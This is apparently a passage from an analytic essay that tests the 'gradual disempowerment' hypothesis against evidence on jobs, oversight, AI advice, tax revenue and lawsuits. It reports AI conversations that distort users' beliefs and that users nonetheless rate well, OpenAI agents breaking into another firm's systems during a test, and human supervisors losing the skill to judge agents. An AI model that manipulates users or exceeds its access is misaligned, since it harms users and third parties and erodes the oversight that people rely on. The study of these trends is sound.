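A fall of 3.8 percent a year adds up to about 12 percent over the period. Young workers also did worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while there was no clear pattern in occupations where people use it as a helper. If AI is replacing workers, it should produce this difference. But workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample.

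Other researchers disagree about the cause. A study by Lambert and Schindler, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found a similar drop in junior hiring that remote work could explain. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern whether or not firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, however, found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. AI has probably cut some entry-level hiring. For the hypothesis to hold, the losses must spread to experienced workers, and so far there are only faint signs of this, among people up to the age of 34.

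The Lab also tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of income, which rises as the workers' share falls. It was rising long before AI, so the same ordinary explanations apply.

### Decisions inside companies and governments

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study for a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Workers were doing fewer tasks themselves and supervising more. Some customer service staff now monitor a chatbot's conversations with customers. One technology company let a language model sort customers' questions but not answer them, because nobody could predict what it would say. Armstrong and Shah saw no significant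 layoffs linked to AI. They also noticed that advertisements for customer service jobs started to decline a year before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the start of the decline.

These findings favour ordinary disruption, though only for the first three years and for established companies, which change slowly. Armstrong and Shah suggest that the larger change might come from new competitors that organise work completely differently.

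Supervisors also have influence only if they can overrule the system and sometimes do. In an August 2026 paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention and eventually lose the skill to judge them. Counting the humans in the loop would not detect this, but a company could record how often its staff reject the AI's proposals. A falling rate might just mean that the proposals have improved, so the company would also need to plant deliberate errors and check whether staff catch them.

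For governments, one rough measure is how much official text AI helps write. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. But officials can still make the decision a press release announces when AI helps draft it, as they did when junior staff wrote the drafts.

### Content and advice

Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new articles on the web, but it also found that humans had written 86 percent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. The share of reading time that goes to AI-made text would be a better indicator of the cultural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe than the share of articles, because AI articles are so cheap to produce that people can publish millions that nobody reads.

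In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people give up their own judgment. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt the AI's value judgments, or act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, and a few who had sent such messages later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

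Two of the findings favour the hypothesis. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave these conversations better ratings than average. If people like advice that weakens their judgment, companies have a reason to supply it. Sharma and colleagues caution that the rise may only reflect a change in who was submitting ratings. They also measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom see what users did next. And people have always taken bad advice from friends, priests and horoscopes, so the rates would mean more alongside a comparison with human advisers. (Two of the four authors also wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, and the other two worked for Anthropic at the time of the study.)

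Experts expect reliance on AI to grow. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a large expert panel. The typical forecast was that AI would assist with about 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent, and that 15 percent of adults would use it daily for companionship or emotional support, up from 6 percent. Both views allow for this growth, so even if it happens, it will be little evidence for one over the other.

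### Tax revenue

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, compares governments that rely on AI profits to oil states. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated, but it is sensible to measure how much governments depend on people's work.

According to the Congressional Budget Office, the US federal government got about a third of its 2025 revenue from payroll taxes, which fall only on work. About half came from individual income tax, mostly on pay but partly on investments, and about 9 percent came from corporate income tax. The government therefore still depends heavily on workers for its revenue. These shares change for ordinary reasons, such as a new tariff or a stock market boom, so a shift of a few points would be weak evidence of gradual disempowerment.

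### Lawsuits and investigations

In autumn 2026 AI companies met the kind of resistance that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The European Commission plans formal investigations of both companies, according to a Reuters report of 4 December.

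These cases show that governments can still act against the leading AI companies. But they concern harm to users, misleading claims and break-ins, not companies replacing workers or handing decisions to AI. The companies could lose every case, fix their safeguards and go on doing both.

The November midterm elections are more relevant, since they "swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Voters who can punish politicians over AI have not lost their influence. But both views predict resistance at this stage, when companies and governments still need people. If new laws limited what companies may delegate to AI, and companies obeyed them, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

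### Three forecasts for 2035

A useful test needs outcomes that are fairly likely under one view and unlikely under the other. Suppose the hypothesis set a date, predicting that people would lose most of their influence by 2045. The table gives the probability of three forecasts for 2035 under that hypothesis and under the view that AI brings ordinary disruption. The probabilities are invented, and readers may want to change them.

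| Forecast for 2035 | Latest figure | Chance if people are losing influence | Chance under ordinary disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US nonfarm business income is below 45% | 52.8% | 50% | 10% |
| Payroll taxes supply less than 25% of US federal revenue | About 33% | 40% | 5% |
| Delaware lets an AI system serve as a company director | Directors must be natural persons | 20% | 2% |

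The first threshold is lower than the existing trend would reach by 2035. Workers' share fell by about 0.4 points a year between 2000 and early 2026, and at that rate it would be about 49 percent in 2035. To reach 45 percent, it would have to fall more than twice as fast. The second forecast concerns payroll taxes, which last supplied less than a quarter of federal revenue in 1970. It is void if Congress cuts the payroll tax rate, because the cut alone could lower that share. The third concerns Delaware because most large American companies are registered there.

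The first two forecasts are not independent, since lower pay means less payroll tax. Suppose that if the first comes true, the chance of the second rises to 70 percent under the hypothesis and 30 percent under ordinary disruption. A reader who initially gives the hypothesis a 20 percent chance and ordinary disruption an 80 percent chance would then revise those probabilities as follows.

| What has happened by 2035 | Belief in the hypothesis |
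|---|---|
| None of the three | 9% |
| Only the fall in workers' share | 30% |
| The falls in workers' share and payroll taxes | 70% |
| All three | 97% |

For the third row, the hypothesis gives the two falls a chance of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and ordinary disruption gives them 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The chances that Delaware has not changed its law are 0.8 and 0.98. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.2 × 0.35 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.70

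If all three forecasts fail, belief in the hypothesis falls by about half. Wages might hold up until automation is nearly complete, so the hypothesis could still be true after a good decade for workers. Its supporters would have to say so now and lower their probabilities. If they only say so in 2035, they will be asking for more time, as Turchin's defenders would have to do over Saudi Arabia.

The calculation also assumes that only two views are possible. Davidson's is a third, in which a few people own the AI and keep control of it. Workers' pay and payroll taxes would also fall if this view were right, so the first two forecasts can't distinguish it from gradual disempowerment. The third forecast helps only a little, because owners might appoint an AI director that they can dismiss at any time.

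### Irreversibility and the cost of waiting

No forecast of this kind can test whether a loss of influence is permanent. People might regain influence the following year, however long they have gone without it. A recovery wouldn't disprove the hypothesis, because its supporters could say that people had not yet passed the point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues don't say where that point is, and people probably couldn't find it without passing it.

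If the hypothesis is right, waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may lose control in steps so small that nobody notices until the forces have ceded authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time to detect the trend early. *Position* similarly argues for passing a tax on AI now, while governments still have a reason to care what their citizens want.

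Early action can be worthwhile even if the hypothesis is probably false. At a 9 percent chance, a measure that would reliably prevent the loss is worth taking if the loss is more than about 11 times as bad as the measure's drawbacks (1 / 0.09 ≈ 11). The same reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough, and officials who feared hereditary decline sterilised hundreds of thousands of people to prevent something that didn't happen. Limiting AI would also mean losing some of its benefits. The uncertainty therefore favours measures that have small drawbacks and are easy to undo. For example, a tax office or a hospital could work without AI for one day a year to test whether its staff can still take over.
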